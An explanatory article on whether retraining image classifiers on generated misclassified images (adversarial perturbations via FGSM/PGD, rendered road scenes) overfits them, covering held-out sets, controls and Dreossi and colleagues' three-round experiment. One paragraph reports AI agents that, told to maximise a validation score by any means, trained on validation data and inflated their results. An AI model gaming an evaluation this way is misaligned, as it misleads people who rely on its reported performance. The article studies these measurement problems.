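# Does repeated retraining on generated misclassified images make image classifiers overfit those images?

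## How a classifier is retrained on images it gets wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Even an accurate network misclassifies some images, and since 2013 researchers have had methods for deliberately producing such images in bulk. They can use these images as training data by attaching the correct labels, retraining the network, and then searching for new images it gets wrong. It is not obvious whether a network retrained this way learns something general or only fits the images it has been given.

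### Training, loss and two senses of overfitting

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with grey values from 0 to 255. A network that classifies these images returns ten probabilities, one per digit, and the digit with the highest probability is its answer.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is during training. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 on the correct digit gives a loss of about 0.01, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats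 this with the next batch. One full pass through the training images is an epoch.

A classifier can have low loss on its training images and still do poorly on new ones, so researchers keep a test set out of training. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the opening example of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, a small network reaches 98.9% accuracy on the training set and 97.8% on the test set, and the book gives this gap of 1.1 percentage points as an example of overfitting. The chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in Dive into Deep Learning calls this difference the generalization gap and uses the term overfitting when the gap is large. For images that a model used to get wrong, the overfitting gap is the model's accuracy on the ones it was trained on minus its accuracy on held-out images of the same kind.

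The word "overfitting" can also describe a change during training. Accuracy on held-out images first rises, then levels off, and may then fall while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. A later chapter of Deep Learning with Python describes overfitting this way, as the stage at which a network learns patterns that are specific to its training data and mislead it on new data.

A network can overfit in one sense but not the other, because the gap between its training and held-out accuracy can grow while its held-out accuracy improves. Suppose a network goes from 90% on training images and 88% on held-out ones to 100% and 92%. Its gap has grown from 2 points to 8, but it has become a better classifier. If further training then lowers held-out accuracy to 89%, the classifier has got worse and training should have stopped earlier. Deep networks are often in the first situation. They can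 fit every training image, yet *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that making them larger or training them for longer often lowers their test error further. At the other extreme, a network trained on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels will still fit the training set, but its held-out accuracy never improves because the labels have no relation to the images. A gap shows that the network has memorised some of its training data, but only held-out accuracy shows whether this did harm. Memorising can do harm. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that held-out accuracy declined in networks that trained on perturbed images.

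### Two kinds of counterexample

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) call a generated image a counterexample if the current model misclassifies it and its correct label is known. An image stops being a counterexample for the retrained model if that model classifies it correctly. The label must be reliable for the image to be useful in training. The two main kinds of counterexample differ in where the label comes from.

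A perturbed image is an existing picture, its source, with the pixels changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Each one keeps the label of its source, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows. That assumption fails if the change is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that someone allowed to change each pixel by more than half of the full brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, for which no label is correct.

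A rendered or synthesised image shows a new scene. Dreossi and colleagues paste cars onto road backgrounds and vary the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast. Because the program places each car, the label can be generated automatically. Their network is an object detector, which draws boxes around cars as well as classifying them, but the retraining works in the same way. They prefer these changes to perturbations scattered over individual pixels because each change corresponds to a meaningful difference in a road scene. The pixel values of such a scene can differ greatly from those of every training image, while a perturbed image always stays close to its source.

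### FGSM and PGD

Random noise rarely produces a small perturbation that works, so the search uses the gradient. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights still and changes the pixels to push the loss up. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

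$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the source image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a small gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient.

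If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the most damaging perturbation within the limit. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the unfavourable direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Because images have many pixels, this shift can be large even though no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification produced by GoogLeNet, an image network, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

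Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ sets any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The first image $x^0$ is usually the source image plus a random permitted perturbation.

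For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient there is +0.004. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so the first step takes the pixel to 125, and if the sign holds, the second takes it to 127. The third step would give 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. By now the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient at this one may have turned negative, in which case the fourth step lowers it to 126. FGSM with the same limit would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 in one step. Pixels must also stay within the brightness scale, so one that starts at 250 can rise only to 255. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*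 (2019) includes this bound in its clipping formula.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a forerunner of PGD, the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a step of 1. The method's rule for choosing the number of steps gives ten when the limit is 8.

### The loop and its three schedules

With a generator in hand, whether an attack or a renderer, the basic procedure runs as follows.

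1. Train the network on the original training set.
2. Run the generator against the current network, and keep the images that the network misclassifies together with their correct labels.
3. Set some of these counterexamples aside for testing and add the others to the training data.
4. Train the network on the enlarged set.
5. Go back to step 2 with the retrained network, until its accuracy is good enough or the search stops turning up failures.

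Dreossi and colleagues follow this pattern, using half of each batch of counterexamples for training and the other half for testing. Other researchers skip or shorten some steps. The largest difference among these methods is how often step 2 happens, because that determines which images the network is repeatedly trained on.

The simplest schedule runs the search once and adds the counterexamples to the training set as a fixed batch. Training then repeats exactly the same images, pixel for pixel. Dreossi and colleagues train each of their models for 65 epochs, so a counterexample in the training set comes up 65 times in one retraining. A network with enough weights can bring its loss on such an image close to zero by memorising it. The batch also becomes outdated, because it contains images the original network got wrong. After a few epochs, the network may get most of them right and fail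 on other images, which go undetected because the search isn't repeated.

A second schedule runs the whole loop several times and keeps the counterexamples from every round in the training set, so the network trains on the older ones again in each later round. Each round searches against the latest network, so the new images are ones it currently gets wrong. But the new images share their sources with the older ones, because the generator perturbs the same photographs or renders scenes from the same stock of cars and road backgrounds. A network could therefore improve from round to round by getting used to how one renderer draws cars.

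The third schedule is adversarial training, which generates perturbed images afresh at every training step and throws them away after use. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, PGD approximates the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on each source image. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst-case losses. The procedure doesn't check whether the network misclassifies a perturbed image, so the network trains both on counterexamples and on images that are only harder than their sources. Mądry and colleagues replaced the original images with the perturbed ones, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original and the loss on its FGSM version.

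In this third schedule, hardly any perturbed image comes up twice. A hundred epochs on MNIST would produce six million perturbed images, but each of the 60,000 original digits would be attacked a hundred times with the same limit and the same number of steps. The random start adds some variety. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times from different points around one image, the resulting perturbations were far apart, at angles of close to 90 degrees to one another, although their losses were nearly equal. FGSM in its original form has no random start, so it always returns the same perturbation for a given image and set of weights.

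Computing time largely determines which schedule researchers use. FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per batch and seven-step PGD needs seven, which slows training but is still practical at every step. Finding misclassified rendered scenes takes much longer. Dreossi and colleagues needed 30 seconds on average to find one counterexample to their original network by random sampling, and longer with the more careful sampling methods they timed. As a result, researchers tend to add rendered counterexamples in batches or rounds, and pixel perturbations at every step. This makes it hard to compare results across the literature. If a network trained on three rounds of road scenes performs differently from one trained with PGD, the difference might come from the schedule or from the kind of image.

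### Szegedy's replaced pool

The first retraining on adversarial examples fits none of these schedules exactly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They saw a use for these images similar to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of finding the training examples a model handles worst and emphasizing them in another round of training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training data throughout. Each example stays in the pool only for a while, so the images repeat less than in a frozen batch and more than in adversarial training.

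With this method, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% on MNIST. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. On 10,000 test digits, the difference between 1.3% and 1.2% is about ten images. Szegedy and colleagues also got improvements only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer inside the network, with a separate pool for each layer, a detail they call essential. Most of the examples that helped were therefore altered layer outputs rather than images. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that perturbing the input image usually worked better in networks whose units have no upper limit on their output, so the question of which to perturb remained unsettled. The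 1.2% figure is weak evidence that retraining on misclassified images alone makes a better classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set. If they were, a network trained on different data should classify them correctly. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second. They then distorted the test images until the first network got every one wrong. The second network trained on the first half misclassified 26.2% of these images, and the network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. When they made the distortions more than 50% larger, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, respectively,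 compared with less than 3% for noise.

The argument holds with a qualification. These perturbations have some effect on networks that share no training data, but at the original strength they mostly affect the network under attack. The 5.9% error rate also means that a network never trained on adversarial examples classified about 94% of the first network's failures correctly, just because it was a different network. Rising accuracy on an earlier model's failures is therefore poor evidence that the new network learned anything from the counterexamples, unless it is compared with a network retrained without them. The argument also doesn't settle whether retraining causes overfitting of its own, since it concerns where adversarial examples come from and not what a network does after training on them.

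Since then, the practice has moved from slow searches and stored pools of examples to generating new examples at every training step, using methods such as FGSM (2014) and PGD (2017). The US standards agency NIST (2025) now counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it requires heavy computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

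## Held-out counterexample sets and what each kind tests

Step 3 of the loop sets some counterexamples aside for testing. The meaning of a high score on them depends on how closely they resemble the training counterexamples. If both groups show the same bus drawn by the same renderer, a network can score well by learning that bus or that renderer. To find out which it learned, researchers need several held-out sets, each differing from the training counterexamples in only one respect.

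### Four things a network can fit

A network may fit only the individual counterexamples it trains on, classifying them correctly but doing no better on others from the same search than if it had never trained on any. Testing on a randomly held-out half of the same batch detects this, because the two halves differ only by chance. Dreossi and colleagues split their batches this way.

A network can also overfit the objects, photographs or backgrounds used to generate the counterexamples. For example, if the renderer draws one bus from many angles and the network learns to recognise that bus from all of them, it will do well on the held-out half, where the same bus appears, but may still fail on other buses. Detecting this requires held-out counterexamples made from sources that contributed nothing to the training data.

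Images from one generator share traits that have nothing to do with their labels. A renderer may give every object the same hard edges, and a diffusion model (a program that turns random noise into a picture) leaves its own textures in its images. A network that has overfitted to one generator's images classifies difficult shapes correctly only when these traits are present, so it will do worse on another generator's counterexamples of the same kinds of object.

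An attack generates perturbed images, and a network can overfit to either the attack's search rule or its limit on the perturbation. The limit determines which images the attack may produce, and the search rule determines which of those it finds. A network can resist the images that FGSM finds while PGD still finds failures within the same limit. It can also resist attacks under one kind of limit but not another. FGSM and PGD limit the change to each pixel, whereas an $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that a network adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations had 83.95% accuracy against that attack and 7.67% against one with a per-pixel limit. A test for this kind of overfitting therefore needs an attack that was not used in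 training.

Retraining can also make the network misclassify images it used to get right. Testing it on the natural test set shows whether ordinary accuracy has fallen, and testing it on the held-out sets from earlier rounds shows whether it has started failing again on the kinds of images those rounds taught it to classify correctly.

### The overfitting gap in round i

Let $f_0$ be the original network and $f_i$ the network after round $i$. The search in round $i$ runs against $f_{i-1}$. Call the counterexamples that go into the training data $A_i$ and those kept for testing $H_i$. The overfitting gap is

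$$G_i = \mathrm{acc}(f_i, A_i) - \mathrm{acc}(f_i, H_i)$$

Each kind of held-out set has its own gap: for unseen sources, $H_i$ contains only their counterexamples. The matching measure of forgetting compares two networks on one earlier set:

$$F_{i,j} = \mathrm{acc}(f_j, H_j) - \mathrm{acc}(f_i, H_j), \qquad j < i$$

A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the network generalizes well, because it also occurs when the network fails on both sets or when the held-out images are near-copies of the training images. The gap also doesn't measure how well the network would have done on $H_i$ without training on the counterexamples.

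### Why any retrained network seems to improve

A classifier scores 0% on its own counterexamples because the set contains only images it misclassified. A detector can get part of an image right, so its score can start above zero. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), in which people wrote unsafe messages that a safety classifier would label safe, notes that the zeros in its results are "by design".

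The old network scores zero on counterexamples chosen because it misclassified them, so a retrained network can only match or beat it. Some of the old network's failures were so narrow that retraining with a different random order of images is enough to reverse them. How many reverse depends on the kind of counterexample. Perturbed images can fail to fool a separately trained network, as Szegedy and colleagues showed, but questions that several models get wrong are more likely to be hard for other models too. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, four models screened the questions. On the 33 that all four got wrong, the other models averaged 28.65%, against 59.02% on questions that two of the four had answered correctly. The difficulty was largely shared, but the other models still scored well above zero, which was the screening models' score on those 33 questions by selection.

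*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of easy text and image questions for language models. Each original question was included only if at least one model in a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five best models, all released after the selection, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Part of that rise is real progress and part comes from the selection rule, which admitted questions that the panel usually got right, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

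The remedy is to retrain a second network in the same way but without the counterexamples, as a control. Its score on $H_i$ shows how much improvement occurs without them, so only the difference between the two networks' scores is evidence that the counterexamples helped. If the control trains on ordinary images from the same generator in place of the counterexamples, this difference isolates the value of choosing failures. If it trains on no new images, the difference also includes the benefit of having seen the generator's images.

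The control should also start from the same weights as the network under test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to filter easy examples out of text test sets. The filtered sets were disproportionately hard for models built on the same pretrained base as the filter. An unrelated control network would therefore have an advantage on images that the tested network misclassified.

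Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned people to write questions either against a live model or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of test sets from other sources. Testing only on held-out counterexamples would have shown the improvement but missed the decline. These are text tasks, but the selection effect does not depend on the kind of data.

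### Fresh searches

A new search against the retrained network returns only images that it misclassifies, so the network's accuracy on them is 0%, however much it has improved. The useful measure is the share of generated images that the network misclassifies, or the time the search takes to find each one.

Robust accuracy is the share of source images on which the attack fails after trying every one, so it is not automatically zero.

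Failure rates are comparable only when the search method stays the same. In 10,000 tries against the same network, Dreossi and colleagues found 103 failures by uniform random sampling and 329 when they concentrated on combinations of cars, backgrounds and settings that had caused trouble before. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), again on text, measured how often crowd workers fooled a model over many rounds. The rate fell for a model updated between rounds but stayed roughly constant for a fixed model, with some variation because different workers took part. Including the old network in every search gives a similar baseline for images.

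### Counterexamples with wrong labels

A network is also marked wrong when its prediction is correct but the label is wrong, so any procedure that collects misclassified images also collects mislabelled ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. By one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that ResNet-50, a common network, misclassifies, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 networks in the main comparison misclassify.

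Wrong labels can create an accuracy gap that looks like overfitting. If 28% of the labels are wrong in both halves, a network that memorises every label in $A_i$ and classifies all other images correctly scores 100% on $A_i$ and 72% on $H_i$. The gap is 28 points, even though the network makes no mistakes on new images.

Rendered scenes largely avoid the problem of wrong labels. In perturbation methods, a mislabelled source photograph counts as a counterexample before any perturbation if the network classifies it correctly. Diffusion models may introduce a different error by generating an image that doesn't match its text description.

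Selecting images that several networks misclassify makes a test less specific to any one network. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) checked such a set by leaving out one selector at a time, and most of the questions stayed in. But in Guo's figures, the share of wrong labels rises when more networks are required to fail. Checking the labels reduces that share. Guo tested 36 other networks on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong, and their accuracy was 22%. It was 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. The confirmed images were still hard, but the original set had understated the networks' accuracy by about half.

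### Near-duplicates across a random split

A random split works only if the images are reasonably independent. *Evaluating the Generalizability and Explainability of Firn Image Classification with Topological Features* (2025) gives an extreme case where they were not. The images were slices of firn (old, compacted snow) taken so close together that neighbours looked alike. After training on a random 75% of them, a small network scored 99.1% on the remaining quarter. When the researchers randomly rotated or reflected each test image, accuracy fell to 31.7%. Some of that fall may be due to the lack of rotated images in training rather than to memorisation. Still, the 99.1% is not evidence that the network would work on firn from elsewhere.

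One precaution is to search for near-copies before splitting the data. *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) groups images by perceptual hash, a short code that similar-looking pictures share, and excludes from training any group that includes test data. A hash will match two almost identical renders of a bus, but probably not the front and the back of the same bus. Splitting by source handles both cases, because the experimenter divides the objects into groups before generating images from them. If there are several rounds of retraining, the division has to be permanent, because training in round 2 on an object held out in round 1 spoils the earlier test set.

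### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In round 2 of a retraining loop, a search renders 20,000 images of 100 objects, and the current network misclassifies 1,000 of them, ten per object. The experimenter sets aside 20 objects with their 200 counterexamples. For each of the other 80 objects, the experimenter adds five randomly chosen counterexamples to the training data and holds out the other five.

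Three further sets contain 200 images each. Two use the 80 training objects, one with a second renderer and the other with the first renderer but a different search rule. The third is the held-out set from round 1. The control network starts from the same weights as the retrained network and trains for as long, but with 400 ordinary renders of the 80 objects in place of the counterexamples.

| Set | Images | Old network | Control | Retrained network |
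|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples in the training data | 400 | 0% | 45% | 99% |
| Held out, same 80 objects | 400 | 0% | 44% | 83% |
| Held out, 20 unseen objects | 200 | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| Same 80 objects, second renderer | 200 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Same 80 objects, different search rule | 200 | 0% | 43% | 80% |
| Held-out set from round 1 | 200 | 74% | 75% | 61% |
| Natural test set | 10,000 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

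The overfitting gap on the same objects is 99 − 83 = 16 points, so the network has memorised some images. It also beats the control by 39 points on new images of those objects, so some of what it learned carries over to them. On unseen objects its lead shrinks to 7 points. The control does about equally well on both sets, so the unseen objects can't be much harder, and most of the gain is specific to the 80 objects. With the second renderer the lead on those objects is 16 points, so much of what the network learned about them depends on how the first renderer draws them. The different search rule hardly changes the lead, so there is no sign that the network has fitted the search. On round 1's failures the network has lost 14 points relative to the control, which the natural test set does not show.

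Whether the 7-point lead on unseen objects is real depends on the sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 images, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each network, and about 4.9 for the difference between them if their errors are independent. But the 200 images show only 20 objects, and a network that fails on one view of an object is more likely to fail on another. If $m$ is the number of images per object and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Kelly and colleagues measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 among variants of the same question. With $\rho = 0.2$ and ten images per object, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error of the difference rises to 8.3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −9 to +23, so the experiment doesn't show whether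 performance on unseen objects improved at all.

The experimenter needs more objects, because rendering more views of the same 20 would help little. The 200 images carry as much information as 71 independent ones, and no number of extra views could raise that above 100.

In a fresh search of 10,000 new renders of 100 further objects, the old network fails on 5.0%, the control on 4.7% and the retrained network on 4.5%. The standard error of the difference between the control and the retrained network is 0.3 points even if every image is independent, so their failure rates are indistinguishable. The retrained network corrects 47% of the old failures on unseen objects, but it also makes new mistakes on images that the old network got right, and a fixed set of old failures can't detect those.

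### Reusing a held-out set

So far each held-out set has been used only once. When retraining is repeated, experimenters are tempted to reuse the set to decide how many counterexamples to add, when to stop training, and which network to search against next. The set then influences the network it is supposed to test. Suppose four retrained networks all have a true accuracy of 47% on unseen objects, and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. The best of the four will score about 50.6% on average, and the extra 3.6 points are luck. The extra would be smaller if the networks made mostly the same mistakes.

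Picking a network's settings on the test set inflates its test accuracy only slightly when the test set is large. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained networks with 30 settings and compared picking the best on a separate validation set with picking it on the test set. On CIFAR-10, picking on the test set inflated test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the ordinary variation between runs. On RTE, a text task with 2,767 examples in total, the inflation was 1.26 to 2.81 points. With a few hundred counterexamples, the inflation is likely to be closer to that on RTE.

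Fregonara and colleagues also found that the rankings of models hardly changed when every model used the test set for tuning. Across their five datasets, only 2 of 40 models changed places. When one model at a time used the test set this way, 18 of 40 overtook a rival. The control therefore needs as many attempts as the counterexample-trained networks, because picking the best of several such networks on $H_i$ and training only one control would favour the counterexamples.

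In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) give a limit on the damage when the held-out set releases very little information. After each attempt, the experimenter learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far. With $n$ independent held-out examples and at most $T$ attempts, the accuracy of the model that makes the $j$-th improvement is, with high probability, within

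$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of its true value, where $\delta_j$ is the permitted chance of error. For 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the margin at 95% confidence grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 examples the same formula gives 7.5 and 14.9 points. These are worst-case margins, and the differences that Bertran and colleagues observed on their five classification datasets, all with at least 5,000 held-out examples, were at most 1.9 points.

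In one study, AI agents that developed models on their own overfit little when they saw only scores, but overfit more when they had the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. With those examples and instructions, validation results at 38 of 102 checkpoints were more than 10% better than results on data the agents never saw, often because the agents had trained on validation examples. In a retraining loop, an experimenter can unintentionally leak information from the test set into the training data by looking at which held-out objects still fail and aiming the next search at similar ones. Keeping a final set of new sources unused until the last round is over avoids this problem.

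Counterexamples can also help to detect this kind of overfitting. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) shift each correctly classified test image by a few pixels to look for a shift that makes the network fail. They leave images that the network already misclassifies unchanged. Counting all the failures equally would exaggerate the error rate, so they weight each one. If the procedure would move $n$ neighbouring images onto the same misclassified image, that image turns up $1+n$ times as often as among ordinary photographs, so it counts as $1/(1+n)$ of an error. When the network is independent of the test images, the weighted and ordinary error rates agree on average. When the network has fitted the test images, the ordinary rate is too low, but the weighted rate should be less affected because it relies partly on shifted images that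 the network has never seen. A large enough difference between the two rates is therefore evidence of overfitting.

When applied to all 1,271,167 ImageNet training images, the method detected with 99.9994% confidence that the VGG16 network had fitted its training data. It detected no fitting to the test set (p = 0.96), but this is weak evidence that there was none. The method also failed to detect the fitting to the training data when Werpachowski and colleagues used a training sample about as small as the test set.

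The first version of the paper, from March 2019, also reported that two network designs had overfitted the CIFAR-10 test set, with 97% confidence for one of them. The final version omits this result and explains that the method does not suit collections of centred images such as CIFAR-10, where a shifted image is less likely to occur than the original. Other evidence also suggests that classifiers have not seriously overfitted these benchmarks. Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Since the shifting method missed known overfitting in a sample of about 50,000 images, it is unlikely to find any in a held-out set of a few hundred counterexamples.

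## A three-round test on synthetic road scenes

Dreossi and colleagues ran the retraining loop for three rounds on rendered road scenes to find out whether the network overfits the counterexamples and whether the search eventually stops finding failures. They tested each retrained network on held-out counterexamples from its own round and from earlier ones, so the results can show forgetting as well as improvement.

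### The detector and the scene generator

The detector, squeezeDet, draws boxes around cars. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of squeezeDet's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars it detects.

An image counts as misclassified when its precision or recall is below 0.75. In a scene with one car, one extra box lowers precision to 0.5, so the image is misclassified. In a scene with three cars, one missed car lowers recall to 0.67, which also counts as misclassified, but one extra box only lowers precision to 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The scores below are precision and recall averaged over all the images in a test set.

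The generator builds each scene, which shows one to three cars, from fourteen numbers. Four select the background and the cars from a library of 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. The other ten set the sideways position and distance of up to three cars, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole picture. For each background, a person marks the stretch of road where a car may stand and the size it should have at the near and far ends. The program scales cars in between.

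The original training set had 1,500 random scenes and the original test set had 750. The network scored 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on the test set.

### Four ways to search for failures

Before running the loop, Dreossi and colleagues compared four samplers, which are rules for choosing which scenes to render and test. Uniform random sampling gives every scene an equal chance. Halton sampling follows a fixed sequence that covers the space more evenly. Cross-entropy sampling starts with a broad distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards scenes that cause failures. The last sampler picks scenes at random but requires a distance of at least 0.5 between counterexamples. Changing the background or a car model adds 1 to the distance, so the rule excludes only scenes that have the same background and cars and differ slightly in the other settings.

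Each sampler produced 1,500 counterexamples to the original network, 750 for training and 750 for testing. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

| Training data | Random test set | Halton test set | Cross-entropy test set | Distance test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 61.7 / 74.3 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 37.2 / 48.7 | 74.3 / 83.7 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.1 / 80.8 | 68.2 / 79.9 | 39.2 / 51.2 | 78.2 / 87.7 |
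| + random | 76.3 / 86.7 | 75.2 / 86.7 | 58.9 / 72.4 | 84.8 / 97.5 |
| + Halton | 79.2 / 86.7 | 78.4 / 87.3 | 56.4 / 66.9 | 86.5 / 96.0 |
| + cross-entropy | 77.8 / 78.0 | 76.3 / 77.2 | 61.4 / 70.1 | 86.7 / 85.4 |
| + distance | 75.2 / 86.4 | 75.6 / 87.2 | 60.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 96.1 |

A network that overfit one sampler's counterexamples should do best on that sampler's test set. The network trained with the matching sampler does best in only four of the eight comparisons (four test sets, each with a precision and a recall), and two of those leads are less than a tenth of a point. Networks tested on their own sampler's counterexamples still do slightly better on average, with 75.7% precision and 85.0% recall, against 74.4% and 82.7% for networks trained with a different sampler. The original network averages 59.0% and 70.6% on the same sets, so most of the improvement carries over from one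 sampler to another.

Cross-entropy sampling gave uneven results. On the other three samplers' test sets, the network trained with it had lower recall than one trained with ordinary augmentation (cropping, flipping and blurring the original images). Even on the cross-entropy test set, training with random or distance-constrained counterexamples produced higher recall. This may be because a sampler that concentrates on the most common failures returns similar scenes. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the better all-round results of Halton sampling to its greater variety, though they didn't test the effect of variety on its own.

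The comparison also lacks a control network trained on 750 extra ordinary scenes from the same generator. The networks with counterexamples were trained on 50% more scenes than the original network, and the larger number of scenes alone may explain some of their 14 to 16 points of extra precision.

### Results of the loop

The retraining loop used only uniform random sampling. In each round, Dreossi and colleagues trained four networks, adding new counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set. They then chose one network, searched for its failures, and added them to that network's training data for the next round, so first-round counterexamples stayed in the training data throughout. In the table, an asterisk marks the network chosen for the next search.

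| Network | Original test set | Held out, round 1 | Held out, round 2 | Held out, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| Round 1, 8% | 98.4 / 98.6 | 76.3 / 87.1 | | |
| Round 1, 17%* | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| Round 1, 35% | 98.4 / 99.1 | 82.3 / 91.1 | | |
| Round 1, 50% | 98.7 / 99.1 | 80.0 / 91.5 | | |
| Round 2, 8% | 99.5 / 99.6 | 72.9 / 86.9 | 71.6 / 86.1 | |
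| Round 2, 17% | 99.5 / 99.5 | 74.2 / 84.2 | 72.9 / 86.3 | |
| Round 2, 35% | 99.3 / 99.6 | 77.3 / 87.2 | 75.7 / 87.6 | |
| Round 2, 50%* | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| Round 3, 8% | 98.9 / 99.7 | 71.1 / 85.7 | 77.3 / 89.9 | 75.8 / 88.6 |
| Round 3, 17% | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |
| Round 3, 35% | 98.3 / 99.4 | 72.7 / 80.6 | 80.9 / 88.2 | 77.0 / 84.8 |
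| Round 3, 50% | 99.1 / 99.6 | 75.1 / 88.1 | 78.9 / 95.7 | 79.0 / 91.7 |

Precision on each new set of counterexamples starts low, at 69.6%, 59.2% and 53.1% in the three rounds, because the images were chosen for the network's errors on them. After retraining, it rises to 76–82% on the first set, 72–82% on the second and 76–88% on the third. Unless selection explains the whole rise, the networks learned more than the individual scenes in the training half.

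Recall on the original test set of ordinary scenes rose for all twelve retrained networks. Precision rose for nine of them and fell by at most 0.2 points for the other three. In the third round, precision ranged from 98.3% to 99.7%.

### What the scores leave open

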